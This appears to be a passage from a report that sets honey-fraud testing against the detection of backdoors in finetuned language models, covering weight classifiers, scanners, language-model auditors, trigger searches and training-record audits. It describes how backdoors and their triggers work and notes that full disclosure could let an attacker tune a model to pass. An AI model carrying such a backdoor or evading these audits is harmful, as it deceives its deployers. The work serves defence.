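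*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most successful approaches, a simple linear classifier trained on the weights of models labelled as clean or poisoned. It multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The researchers first selected a subset of the weights, standardised them, subtracted the weights of a reference model and aligned the models so that differences in the order of units would not affect the comparison. The detector worked well on many of the TrojAI data sets, but not all.

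This shows that backdoors can leave a consistent trace in weights, at least when the models are made in similar ways. But the method is two-class, so a team with only clean finetunes can't train it. The hidden models in a TrojAI round also came from much the same production process as the published ones, like new food samples from the same farm.

The programme's final report identifies weight analysis and trigger inversion as the two main ways to detect backdoors. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. The report also describes "natural" trojans, patterns that have this effect even though nobody planted them. Natural trojans make the false-positive rate harder to define, because a detector that finds one has found a real weakness in a model whose supplier did nothing wrong. Before counting false alarms, a team therefore has to decide whether "clean"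 means that nobody planted a backdoor or that the model has no trigger.

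## Honey: when a flagged sample may be genuine

People in the honey trade also disagree about what counts as genuine. For more than ten years, laboratories have flagged honey sold in Britain, and sellers have replied that the tests were wrong. Much of the dispute is about whether the reference honeys were good enough to justify flagging the samples. It is unusually well documented.

The Codex standard defines honey as what bees make from nectar or plant secretions and leave in the comb "to ripen and mature". UK law forbids adding any other food ingredient. But honey consists mainly of fructose, glucose and water, so a fraudster can dilute it with a cheap syrup made of the same sugars.

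### Syrups that pass the older test

The established test for added syrup measures carbon isotopes. Corn and sugar cane take in carbon dioxide by a pathway called C4, which leaves slightly more carbon-13 in their sugar than the C3 pathway that most nectar plants use. *Honey authenticity* (Walker, Cowen and colleagues, 2022) puts the test's detection limit at 7% cane or corn syrup. The test can't detect syrup from rice, wheat or sugar beet, because these are also C3 plants. A newer version, which measures different sugars separately, can detect some C3 syrups.

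Fraudsters have adapted to these tests. Food Manufacture's *Honey authenticity* describes rice, wheat and beet syrups tailored to match the sugars in honey. According to the Honey Authenticity Project, which campaigns against honey fraud, some manufacturers advertise that their syrup "passes C3/C4 analysis".

NMR seemed promising because it records many substances at once. The commercial version measures individual sugars and compares a sample's whole fingerprint with those of thousands of reference honeys.

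### Supermarket honey in 2019 and 2020

In November 2019, Tesco withdrew an own-brand honey that Richmond Council in London had tested with NMR. Adrian Charlton of Fera Science, a British laboratory, told The Grocer that he blamed the result on an unsatisfactory database. He said Fera had tested Tesco honey and found it "absolutely fine", though it isn't clear whether this was the same batch. Chris Elliott, a professor of food safety in Belfast, warned against assuming that the test was wrong and said Tesco should carry out a full audit if the test had been independently validated.

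A year later, the Daily Mail reported that supermarkets' own-brand honeys were "bulked out" with rice and corn syrups. A South American beekeeping organisation had commissioned tests of 13 such honeys. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) passed three of the laboratory's certificates to the Government Chemist, the UK's official referee in disputes over food tests. Walker and colleagues examined the 177 results, some of which are in the table.

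| Measurement | Honey 1 | Honey 2 | Honey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 isotope test | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Diastase activity (legal minimum 8) | 4.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| HMF by chromatography, mg/kg (legal maximum 40) | 25.6 | 37.2 | 15.1 |
| HMF by NMR, mg/kg | 37 | 51 | 21 |
| Psicose, g per 100 g | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Whole NMR fingerprint | Typical | Atypical | Atypical |
| Foreign sugars by NMR | Reported | Reported | Reported |

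The laboratory summarized its results in seven verdicts for each of the three honeys, and 20 of the 21 were "noncompliant". The individual results were less clear. The first honey's NMR fingerprint was typical, but the laboratory reported foreign sugars in it without naming them. The second honey passed one test for HMF, a substance that forms when honey ages or gets hot, and failed the other. The laboratory also treated psicose, a rare sugar, as suspicious, although it acknowledged that honey can in rare cases naturally contain up to 0.3 g per 100 g, and none of the three honeys exceeded that level.

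Walker and colleagues called the evidence for adulteration "under-developed", but the honeys may still have been adulterated. All three had less than the legal minimum of diastase, an enzyme that bees add to honey, though long storage could have reduced it.

HAP reports that the British jars it tested also passed the newer isotope test, and takes this as a sign that fraudsters choose syrups that will pass it. That may be true, but the jars would also have passed if the honey were genuine.

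### Fourteen honeys and two laboratories

Walker and colleagues also describe a small study from 2020 in which beekeepers sent the same 14 honeys to two laboratories. Both laboratories used high-resolution mass spectrometry, which identifies possible syrup markers by the precise masses of their molecules. They both suspected syrup in four of the honeys but disagreed about another four.

Each laboratory also used a second technique. In one, an isotope test did not support the mass spectrometry results for four honeys, and in the other, NMR did not support them for three. No honey failed all three techniques across both laboratories.

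The disagreement over mass spectrometry is the most worrying result, because at least one laboratory must have misjudged each of those four honeys. The isotope results are weaker evidence of a mistake. Walker and colleagues presume the laboratory used a C4 test, which would miss rice or beet syrup.

### Does early harvesting create fraud markers?

In China and other humid countries, beekeepers often take honey from the hive before the bees have finished drying it, and processors remove the remaining water by machine. Critics argue that the result isn't honey under the Codex definition because it hasn't matured in the hive. Defenders reply that nomadic beekeepers in a humid climate have to collect honey early and dry it to prevent fermentation. At a European Commission meeting in 2018, experts generally agreed that the law doesn't properly define immature honey.

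British importers argue that this practice can make genuine honey fail fraud tests. One example involves mannose, a sugar found in some rice syrups. Yeast can multiply in wet honey, and enzymes in the honey may then break down the yeast's cell walls and release mannose. Defra's *Framework for interrogation of honey authenticity databases* (2025), prepared by experts for the UK's food and environment ministry, accepts that this explanation may be sound in theory but notes that no experiment has demonstrated it.

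The framework cites a study of 61 acacia honeys sold in Italy, which detected mannose in all 15 Chinese honeys and none of the 46 European ones. Either early harvesting or added syrup could explain this. The researchers suspected that beekeepers had overfed their bees with syrup while nectar was available, which many people consider malpractice rather than adulteration. Another Chinese honey, from an authenticated source, contained no detectable mannose, but one sample can't settle the question. A better test would compare the markers in early honey, dried by machine, with those in late honey from the same hives.

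If the importers are right, the laboratories measured the mannose correctly and the honey differs from the reference set. It is fraudulent only if the law forbids traders to call early-harvested honey "honey".

### What the surveys found

People who trust the tests can cite several surveys with very high failure rates. A European Commission investigation published in 2023 found 46% of the honeys it sampled suspicious, including all ten from the UK. "Suspicious" is a weaker finding than "adulterated". Which?, a consumer organisation, also notes that nobody knows where the honey originated. Defra later asked an expert group which of the survey's methods deserved the most weight.

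*Honey authenticity* (Elahi and Oswald, 2020) reports that only 1% of the 147 UK samples in an earlier Commission survey failed because of added sugars. That survey didn't use NMR. The rise from 1% to 100% could reflect more fraud, better tests or a different choice of honeys, and the surveys alone can't distinguish between these.

In 2024, campaigners submitted 30 honeys for a DNA test. Asian Trader's *British beekeepers urge retailers to stock local honey* reports that 24 of the 25 imported honeys were atypical, while all five from British beekeepers were typical. Five samples without a false alarm are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 45% for British honey, and they provide almost no evidence about the rate for genuine honey from China or Mexico.

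HAP counted 72 test failures among its British jars and only four in a comparable set from Spanish shops. If the tests flagged genuine honey at random, the Spanish jars should have failed about as often. However, Spanish shops may sell more European honey, which the reference databases may cover better.

Elliott (2020), in *The bitter taste of honey analysis*, doubted that honey fraud was widespread in Britain. An industry network there collects the results of more than 50,000 food authenticity tests each year, and Elliott knew of no honey among them that had proved to be adulterated. This is reassuring only if the tests could detect modern syrups, and Elliott doesn't say which tests the companies used.

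### Why a closed database makes a flag hard to contest

Elliott also doubted that the NMR database for honey was nearly as large as the one for wine, which had over 25,000 samples. Bruker, which makes the NMR instrument, replied that its honey database had 18,000 samples from many countries, seasons and flowers, and that regulators had access to it.

A database of that size can still lack the kind of honey being tested. After 2018 media reports of adulterated honey in Australian supermarkets, a government review raised the concern that the "typical" ranges came mainly from European and Asian honeys. Sales of Australian honey reportedly fell by 15% to 30%, costing the industry more than $10 million.

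A company accused of selling adulterated honey would want to know whether the database includes honey like its own, how the database's owner verified the samples, and which ones the owner left out. If the database is secret, the company can't find this out, so it can't show that the comparison was unfair, though it can still present its purchase records.

Elahi and Oswald record that someone at a 2019 seminar asked Bruker how it knew that its reference honeys were authentic. Bruker said that partners collected the honeys under a protocol, and that it checked them with traceability records and laboratory tests and removed outliers, about 10% of the samples. It said it wasn't completely certain that the rest were authentic, but it was certain that there would be no false positives.

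That last claim is hard to accept, because removing genuine but unusual honeys tightens the boundary and causes more false positives. In the worst case, if all the removed samples were genuine and stood out only by their fingerprints, the test would flag about one in ten similar honeys. Some of the outliers were presumably adulterated, so the real figure should be lower, but outsiders can't calculate it without seeing the removed samples. Bruker said it had since begun collecting samples directly from hives.

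### Official advice: weigh all the evidence

In December 2015, the FSA advised local authorities not to take enforcement action over added sugar on the basis of NMR alone. In *From beehive to jar*, Mumford (2021), who headed the agency's science directorate, explained that a reference database should represent the natural variation in honey and ideally be open to scrutiny. This wasn't always the case, so the advice still applied.

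Since 2018, the FSA has recommended a "weight of evidence" approach. An inspector combines the NMR result with other tests, traces the honey back towards the beekeeper and talks to the business. The inspector can also check the mass balance, which shows whether the company bought enough honey to account for what it sold. If a supplier sold 100 tonnes but bought only 80, flaws in the NMR database would not explain the missing 20.

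European food-safety guidance divides this work into three steps: group similar evidence, weigh each group, and combine the results. The weight depends on how reliable and relevant the evidence is and how well it agrees with the rest. This is sensible, but two inspectors could still weigh the same evidence differently.

The 57 people at the 2019 seminar supported NMR as a tool but agreed that it wasn't yet suitable for enforcing the rules on added sugar. They were divided over whether outsiders should examine the existing databases. Two database owners offered to open theirs to the authorities, but only in disputes over formal enforcement. Such disputes may be rare, because the FSA had advised against enforcement based on NMR alone.

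### How to examine a database

Defra and the Government Chemist then funded the framework for examining honey databases. Michael Walker chaired the working group, which included honey laboratories, forensic experts, statisticians and a food-law barrister. The group wasn't entirely neutral. Its secretary, David Hoyland, had publicly criticised the databases in 2019, and Defra's *Framework Document for Interrogation of Honey Authenticity Databases* lists him under The Honey Association, a trade body. Some major database owners declined to take part.

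The April 2025 framework recommends that a small independent group examine a database for a particular case. The investigators should know about the honey trade, honey analysis and databases, and disclose any conflicts of interest. They have 150 questions to ask the owner.

The first questions are about the database's scope, that is, what the owner built it for and how that purpose has changed. Many databases begin as exploratory projects and gain new uses later. Questions about composition cover which samples the owner accepted, which it rejected and why. The acceptance rules may have changed, so older samples may be less well verified.

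The largest group, 89 questions, concerns metadata on each sample's origin, such as who collected it and when. Investigators use this metadata to trace samples to their source and to judge whether the database is representative. The database should cover the relevant flowers, regions, bee species, seasons and processing methods, and one for the world market should also reflect where the world's honey comes from.

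Investigators also need to know which part of the database the laboratory used. A mānuka honey could get a different verdict when compared with all honeys than when compared only with other mānuka honeys. Blends are especially difficult because the laboratory usually has to ask the packer what they contain before it can interpret the result.

Database owners want to protect their intellectual property. The group therefore considered a data trust, a legal and technical arrangement for sharing data confidentially, but left its development to a future project. In a court case, a judge can already order a party to disclose relevant data, with parts blacked out.

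The group tested the questions with one database owner, who could answer most of them fairly easily. The test showed that the questions were practical, but it wasn't an audit of the database.

### From a flag to the strength of the evidence

Even with a good database, a laboratory has to decide how strongly a result points to fraud. Reports often use vague phrases such as "it is possible", which are almost impossible to refute. The second part of *Honey authenticity* (Walker, Cowen and colleagues, 2022) proposed borrowing evaluative reporting, a method from forensic science.

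The laboratory first states two rival propositions, for instance that the honey is adulterated and that it is genuine. They can't both be true, they should cover every relevant possibility, and the laboratory should choose them before it evaluates the results. It then calculates the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(finding, if adulterated) / P(finding, if genuine)

Defra's framework illustrates this with AFGP, a substance found in many rice syrups. Two studies found none in 160 and 106 authentic Chinese honeys. For the smaller study, the framework cautiously supposes that the next authentic honey would have contained AFGP, which gives a rate of 1 in 107, or 0.9%. It also assumes that 95% of adulterated honeys contain AFGP:

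LR = 0.95 / 0.009 ≈ 105

Combining both studies lowers the rate to 0.37% and raises the ratio to about 256. The 95% figure is only an illustration and seems high, because fraudsters also use syrups without AFGP. If only 20% of adulterated honeys contained AFGP, the ratio would fall to about 54.

The framework translates these numbers into words using a scale from European forensic guidance.

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first proposition |
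|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| Above 10,000 | Very strong |

A ratio of 500 is "moderately strong" on this scale but "strong" on another version that Walker and colleagues cite, so a report should always include the number.

For an untargeted test, the likelihood ratio of a flag is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. The honey test that Nichani and colleagues used as an example has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% under USP's definitions, so its ratio is 18. An "atypical" result, which in USP's sense means only that the sample is unlike the reference set, would therefore be moderate evidence of adulteration. To provide strong evidence at the same detection rate, the test would need a false-positive rate of 0.09% or less. To show this by counting,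 a lab would have to test over 3,000 genuine honeys without a false alarm.

### The ratio is not the probability of fraud

A likelihood ratio of 105 means that the finding is 105 times more probable if the honey is adulterated than if it is genuine. Taking it to mean that the honey is 105 times more likely to be adulterated than genuine is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Walker and colleagues repeat the well-known example that a cow has four legs, but an animal with four legs isn't necessarily a cow.

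The probability of fraud also depends on how common fraud is among such honeys. The odds of fraud after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If 1% of these honeys are adulterated, the odds before the test are 1 to 99, and a likelihood ratio of 105 raises them to 105 to 99.

| Share of honeys adulterated | Probability of fraud after a finding with LR = 105 |
|---|---|
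| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

Walker told Food Manufacture that published estimates of honey fraud range from 10% to 70%, depending on the jurisdiction. Under evaluative reporting, the laboratory leaves a starting probability of fraud out of its report because choosing one would be subjective. The court or regulator has to judge how likely fraud is from all the evidence.

### Low diastase as evidence

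Walker and colleagues tried the method on the low diastase values in the three supermarket honeys. Their first proposition was that a honey's diastase was untypical of official levels, and their second was that age or heating explained the low value. Under the first proposition, a value below 8 is practically certain, so they set its probability at 1.

For the second proposition, they used a survey of genuine honeys. More than 92% of about 20,000 samples from beekeepers had a value above 8, as did more than 88% of about 1,000 samples from shops. So up to 8% of beekeepers' honeys and 12% of shop honeys would have a low value:

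1 / 0.08 = 12.5

1 / 0.12 = 8.3

The second figure is weak evidence. The first is just inside the moderate band, but Walker and colleagues advise treating the boundary conservatively and describe the support as slight, limited or weak in both cases. A result below a legal minimum looks damning on a certificate, but it may be fairly common in genuine honey.

The later working group recognised a flaw in the example. The first proposition already includes the finding, so the finding is certain whenever the proposition is true. If the proposition were instead that someone had added syrup, the laboratory would need to know what share of adulterated honeys have low diastase. If half did, the ratios would fall to about 6 and 4. The working group dropped the example because the law sets a fixed minimum. For such limits, a laboratory can report whether the honey complies, allowing for measurement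 error.

### When the ratio depends on the reference honeys

The likelihood ratio for mannose depends heavily on which honeys count as genuine. The first three ratios in the table come from the framework, which again assumes that 95% of adulterated honeys contain the marker. The last row gives the same calculation for Chinese acacia honey alone.

| Assumption about genuine honey | Share containing mannose | Likelihood ratio |
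|---|---|---|
| Mannose is rare | 1% | 95 |
| All honeys in a survey of 5,300 were genuine | 8% | 12 |
| All 61 acacia honeys in the Italian study were genuine | 25% | 4 |
| All 16 Chinese acacia honeys were genuine | 94% | 1 |

If the importers' theory is right, mannose is no evidence against a Chinese acacia honey, even though it could be good evidence against a European one. To find out whether the theory is right, the laboratory needs verified Chinese honeys, including some that beekeepers harvested early, because measuring the suspect honey more precisely can't answer that question.

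Laboratories can sometimes build a stronger case by multiplying the ratios of several findings. In the framework, multiplying 9.5 for caramel by 256 for AFGP gives about 2,430, which counts as strong support. Multiplying is valid only if the findings are independent. Measuring mannose by both NMR and mass spectrometry gives only one piece of evidence. Different substances can also share an innocent cause. Fermentation produces glycerol, for example, so if yeast also releases mannose, multiplying the ratios for both would exaggerate the evidence against early-harvested honey.

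### Reception in 2026

The government published the framework on 28 November 2025. In 2026, Food Manufacture called it "a tangible route forward", but the article relies heavily on Walker, who chaired the group. The trade remains divided. The Grocer's *What's the truth behind honey fraud claims?* describes infighting and accusations of fraud, and quotes a honey company's PR executive who threatened the magazine with lawyers.

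Some laboratories prefer to rely less on fingerprint databases. In a March 2026 statement, Eurofins, a large testing company that sells mass spectrometry tests, argued that mass spectrometry can find adulterants that "database-driven profiling" misses. But a marker test also needs reference honeys, to show that the marker doesn't occur naturally in genuine honey.

Regulators also still use NMR. The Australian industry body AHBIC describes a government survey of imported honey, sampled in late 2025, that used NMR alongside the tests required by law. In the EU, a 2024 directive is a step toward common methods of detecting added sugar.

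The framework was proposed in the hope that commercial databases with more than 20,000 entries would provide the data for reliable likelihood ratios. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a ratio, or the results of using the 150 questions to examine a commercial honey database.

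## What to do with a flagged model

Neural Sentinel, a scanner for backdoors in language models, labels each model backdoored, suspicious or clean. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) reported the scanner's labels for 22 models.

| Models | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner tries rare tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual internal activations, and checks whether the model's output contains requests for actions such as running a program. It labels a model "backdoored" only if it finds such a request. Weaker anomalies lead to the label "suspicious", and all 17 clean models had some. The scanner's baseline for activations comes from ordinary text, so rare tokens can look unusual even in a clean model. In food fraud screening, this would be considered a problem with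 the reference set. If the baseline had included clean models' reactions to the same rare tokens, the scanner could probably have passed some of the 17 models.

### Why "suspicious" can't clear a model

A verdict can clear a model only if clean models receive it much more often than backdoored ones. Here the scanner rated all the clean models and one of the five backdoored models "suspicious", which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.2. If 1% of models have a backdoor, this verdict lowers the probability to about 0.2%, so "suspicious" is weak evidence against a backdoor, despite its name. But with only five backdoored models tested, the true share rated "suspicious" could be as high as 66%, which would make the verdict almost uninformative. Tanveer also refined the scanner's rule on models from this panel, so the results may overstate how well it works.

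The verdict doesn't help a team set priorities either, because 18 of the 22 models received it and it doesn't indicate which one has the backdoor. Tanveer presents the scanner as a triage tool and acknowledges that someone would have to review all the clean models.

A "backdoored" verdict is more useful because it comes with evidence that a person can check, such as a rare token that makes the model output a request to open the calculator. There were no false alarms among 17 clean models, but that only shows that the false-positive rate is probably below 16%, so the likelihood ratio could be as low as 5.

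### Two language models as auditors

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, in which two language models audited 217 models. The auditors could inspect each model's weights and run it, and had up to two hours to call it tampered, clean or undetermined. The researchers had planted backdoors in 114 of the models and left the other 103, all public models, unedited.

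| Auditor | Models | Tampered | Clean | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 backdoored | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 backdoored | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors had few false alarms. Astra never called a model clean, so a team that requires a "clean" verdict before deployment could not have used any of the 103 public models. Opus called 96 of them clean, but it also called 47 of the backdoored models clean.

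Opus called 41% of backdoored models and 93% of unedited ones "clean", which gives that verdict a likelihood ratio of 0.44. Astra's "undetermined" has a ratio of 0.27. If 1% of models have a backdoor, Opus's "clean" lowers the probability of a backdoor to 0.44%, and Astra's "undetermined" lowers it to 0.28%. Astra's "undetermined" was therefore slightly better evidence of a clean model than Opus's "clean". A team should judge a verdict more by how often backdoored and clean models receive it than by its name.

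These ratios are rough because all 114 backdoored models were variants of only three base models, and each auditor examined each model once. "Unedited" also means only that the researchers hadn't changed the model, so one of the public models could in principle contain someone else's backdoor.

### From a flag to a probability

The reviewer in Bulut's main experiment flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag is therefore

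LR = (40/47) / (7/320) = 0.851 / 0.0219 ≈ 39

On the European forensic scale, this is "moderate" support for a backdoor. To get the probability that a flagged update has a backdoor, the team also needs to know how common backdoors are among the updates it receives. Suppose it receives 100,000 updates and 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor. The reviewer would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored updates and about 2,185 of the 99,900 clean ones, so about 3.7% of the 2,270 flagged updates would have a backdoor.

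| Share of updates with a backdoor | Probability after a flag | Probability without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 0.015% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 0.15% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 1.7% |

Nobody knows which row's starting probability is realistic. A honey laboratory can leave that choice to the court, but a team reviewing its own supplier has to make it itself. The team should probably try several starting probabilities and see whether its decision changes.

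The ratio of 39 is also uncertain. If the true false-positive rate is 4.07%, the upper limit in Bulut's study, the ratio falls to 21, and the 28% in the table becomes 17%. The ratio depends more on the kind of backdoor. The reviewer flagged 2 of 16 updates with the two harmful changes that Gemini proposed, which gives a ratio of less than 6. The absence of a flag is almost no evidence against those kinds of backdoor, so the last column applies only to redirects like the one Bulut planted.

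The team should also read the reviewer's findings. The reviewer described the redirect in every correct flag, but named an unrelated word such as "root" in most of the false alarms. A finding that makes no sense as an attack deserves less weight, although an attacker could choose a domain that looks like an ordinary word.

A 3.7% chance of a backdoor is far too low to accuse a supplier, but it can justify further tests. If a backdoor would cost the company $1 million and the tests cost $5,000, the expected loss from deploying the model is $37,000, so the tests are worth paying for.

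### Why a second run adds little

A second flag from the same reviewer adds nothing to the first, so the likelihood ratio stays at 39. Bulut had the reviewer read 31 pages a second time, and the verdict on each page stayed the same. When a repeated test always gives the same answer, the second answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only if the two flags were independent could the team multiply their ratios to get about 1,500.

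Changing the brief helps only slightly. When the brief allowed a redirect that the update didn't make, the reviewer again flagged five of its seven false alarms and at least 39 of its 40 correct detections. The second flag therefore has a ratio of roughly

(39/40) / (5/7) ≈ 1.4

This raises the combined likelihood ratio from 39 to about 53. If 1 in 100 updates has a backdoor, the probability that the flagged update has one rises from 28% to 35%.

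In food testing, repeating a test can reveal a mislabelled sample or a faulty instrument, but not a gap in the reference set, such as a missing breed of cow. For models, repeating the calculation on the same files rules out even fewer errors, because the files don't change. It would be better to make new reference updates with different data, and better still to use different training settings.

Walker and colleagues suggest the cautious rule of using only the larger of the two likelihood ratios when the results of two honey tests may be related. They also cite USP's advice that a single atypical result should lead to further analyses and is generally not enough evidence by itself.

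### Comparing outputs

A confirmatory test should not fail for the same reasons as the first test. Hurtado's audit for models whose refusals have been removed combines two measures for this reason. The weight measure catches some kinds of removal that the activation measure misses, but it also flags too many harmless edits.

When a reviewer has flagged an update from its weights, Bulut's output comparison is the second test that needs the fewest resources. Its detection rate of 46 in 47 and false positive rate of 1 in 160 give a likelihood ratio of about 157 for a flag. The table shows what a second flag would mean under different assumptions.

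| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | If 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor | If 1 in 100 has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag from the weights | 39 | 3.7% | 28% |
| Same test again, different brief | 53 | 5.0% | 35% |
| Output comparison also flags, larger ratio only | 157 | 14% | 61% |
| Output comparison also flags, treated as independent | 6,100 | 86% | 98% |

The true figure is probably between those in the last two rows. The two tests measure different things, but the same language model reads both pages, and an unusual training recipe could affect both. The study has too few false alarms to show how often they occur together. The ratio of 157 is based on a single false alarm. The true false-positive rate could be almost 3%, which would lower the ratio to about 33.

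If the output comparison doesn't flag the update, that result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.02. If the two tests are treated as independent, this brings the probability of a backdoor to slightly below its value before the first flag. But this applies only to backdoors that change ordinary predictions, as Bulut's redirect did.

### Searching for a trigger

The most convincing evidence is a working trigger, because the team can then watch the backdoor operate. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and a prompt made of special markers from the chat format can make a model reproduce parts of those examples. The scanner collects this text, extracts short phrases and ranks them by how closely their effect on the model resembles a trigger's. One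 sign of a trigger is that the model concentrates on the phrase and largely ignores the rest of the prompt.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show a low false-positive rate, but this matters less because the team can check a flag by trying the suggested phrase on the model.

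Khilar's method can also give an auditor a starting point for finding the trigger. On two small models, its top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and an auditor could then try phrases containing that word. The auditor may not need the exact phrase, since Microsoft found that part of a trigger often activates a backdoor.

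To test a candidate phrase, the team can use the design of Bulut's behaviour check: 100 prompts with the phrase, 100 with a similar but unrelated phrase, and 100 with neither. The team should also run the prompts through the base model. If only the updated model misbehaves, and only with the candidate phrase, the team has found hidden behaviour that the finetuning added. If the base model reacts the same way, the supplier probably didn't cause it.

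A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The scanner missed 5 of the 41 models, so this result is fairly good evidence against a backdoor with a fixed output. Microsoft warns that the scanner has more trouble when the output varies, as with insecure code, and recommends using it alongside other defences. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested sampling for memorised triggers on a backdoor related to obsession with Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. This experiment tested the sampling and not Microsoft's full scanner, but it shows that sampling may reveal little about a backdoor.

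Tanveer's smaller tests also had mixed results. A rule based on weight differences flagged two backdoored models but also a harmless finetune, whose largest anomaly (14.1 standard deviations) was close to that of one backdoored model (14.6). Sampling text was more informative for that backdoored model, because 31 of 39 outputs contained the text that the backdoor was meant to produce, but none of the other backdoored model's outputs did. Tanveer doesn't report the same sampling test for the harmless finetune, so the test's false-positive rate is unknown.

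### Examining training records

Neither test shows how a backdoor got into the model. To find out, the team needs the supplier's training data and records, which serve a similar purpose to a honey company's purchase records.

If 4% of the examples are poisoned, as in Bulut's weakest backdoored updates, a random sample of 100 has a 98% chance of including at least one poisoned example. If 0.1% are poisoned, the chance is 10%. The flag can make the search for poisoned examples much more efficient. For instance, after a finding about host names, a script can list every example whose answer uses a different host from the task.

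A language model can also read the finetuning data. Bulut cites an auditing agent by Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) that had this data and could query the model before and after finetuning. In audits of eight harmful finetunes, it flagged the model 56.2% of the time, at a threshold that gave 1% false positives. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 56, but the false-positive rate comes from repeated audits of only five harmless finetunes.

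A dishonest supplier could provide clean data that it didn't use to train the model. *ReplayAudit* (2026) proposes sealed training records, from which an auditor picks parts of the training to rerun. In the current version, the supplier has to disclose the saved models and data batches for those parts, and rerunning them requires compatible hardware and software. A successful replay supports the supplier's account of that part of the training. It doesn't show that the data are harmless, so someone still has to inspect them.

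If the team has no sealed records, it can finetune its own copy of the base model on the supplied data. If the same finding appears, the data probably caused it, and the supplier may not have known. If it doesn't appear, the supplier may have used other data or settings, and the team should ask which.

### From flag to decision

Fonterra treats an alert as a reason to investigate, and a team can do the same with a flagged model. A reasonable sequence is as follows:

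1. The team keeps its old model in use and stores the flagged file with its hash, so that everyone later tests the same file.
2. It checks for its own mistakes, such as the wrong base model, an outdated brief or reference updates of the wrong type.
3. It writes down the possible explanations and what each would predict.
4. It compares outputs and, if the flag remains plausible, searches for a trigger.
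5. It asks the supplier for the training records, then describes the finding and asks for an explanation.
6. It tests that explanation.
7. It decides what to do with the update and records the reasons.

The third step comes from forensic practice. Walker and colleagues recommend stating the rival propositions before laboratory work begins, if possible, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to the results afterwards. For a model, one proposition might be that it contains a hidden redirect, and the other that an honest supplier used settings outside the reference set.

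Asking for records before describing the finding makes it harder for a dishonest supplier to remove the relevant examples. But the supplier needs to know the finding to respond properly, so the team shouldn't withhold it for long. The team also shouldn't accuse the supplier at this stage, since the supplier may be a victim of poisoned data.

A good explanation is one the team can test. Suppose the supplier says it used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which caused two false alarms in Khilar's experiments. The team can train several clean updates at that rate and screen them. If the method flags most of them, the original flag is no longer much evidence of a backdoor, and the probability of one returns to roughly what it was before the flag. The update could still contain a backdoor, because a supplier can use both a low learning rate and poisoned data.

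The decision then depends on the evidence and on how much damage the model could do.

| Result of the investigation | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| A trigger works | Reject the update and warn the supplier and other users |
| Two different tests flag it, but no trigger works | Reject it or request retraining on inspected data |
| Only the first test flags it, and the explanation holds up | Accept it, with limits on what its code can access if the risk is high |
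| Only the first test flags it, and the supplier provides no records | Keep the old model unless waiting costs more than the risk |

Refusing an update privately requires less evidence than accusing a supplier publicly. Walker and colleagues argue that the criminal standard, "beyond reasonable doubt", seems appropriate even for informal reports of honey fraud, because an accusation can seriously damage a business. That standard would be too strict for deciding which model to deploy, since a team can reject an update just because it isn't sure about it. The standard makes more sense for a public claim that a supplier planted a backdoor.

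Automatic rejection can also shut out an honest supplier whose unusual recipe keeps triggering alerts. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), a study of text classifiers, recommends using audit results to decide which items a person should review, and allowing appeals. The study deals with individual inputs, but the same safeguards would help such a supplier. If the investigation shows that the flagged update is clean, the team can add updates made with that recipe to its reference set.

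### What the report should disclose

The supplier can't contest a report that only calls its model "suspicious". Walker and colleagues want a honey report to contain enough information for an impartial observer to interpret each result, including an estimate of the strength of the evidence. Without this estimate, they want the report to state clearly that it can't support a definitive judgement.

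The report on a flagged model should identify the exact files by their hashes, include the brief, and describe how the team made the reference updates and when it set the threshold. It should give the finding and the results of every other test, including those that found nothing. Error rates should come with the underlying counts and the kinds of backdoor tested. "The method flagged 7 of 320 clean updates trained with these settings" is more useful to a supplier than "the method has a low false-positive rate", because the supplier can check whether its own settings were different.

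As with honey, the report should give the likelihood ratio as a number and keep it separate from any assumption about how common backdoors are.

Full disclosure could help an attacker adjust a model until it passes. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* recommends restricting access to audit scores for a similar reason. Walker and colleagues suggest that honey laboratories with this concern could show their data confidentially to a competent independent body, such as the Government Chemist. An auditing team could likewise give the supplier the finding, the error rates and the reference recipe, and show the scripts and exact scores only to an outside auditor both sides accept.
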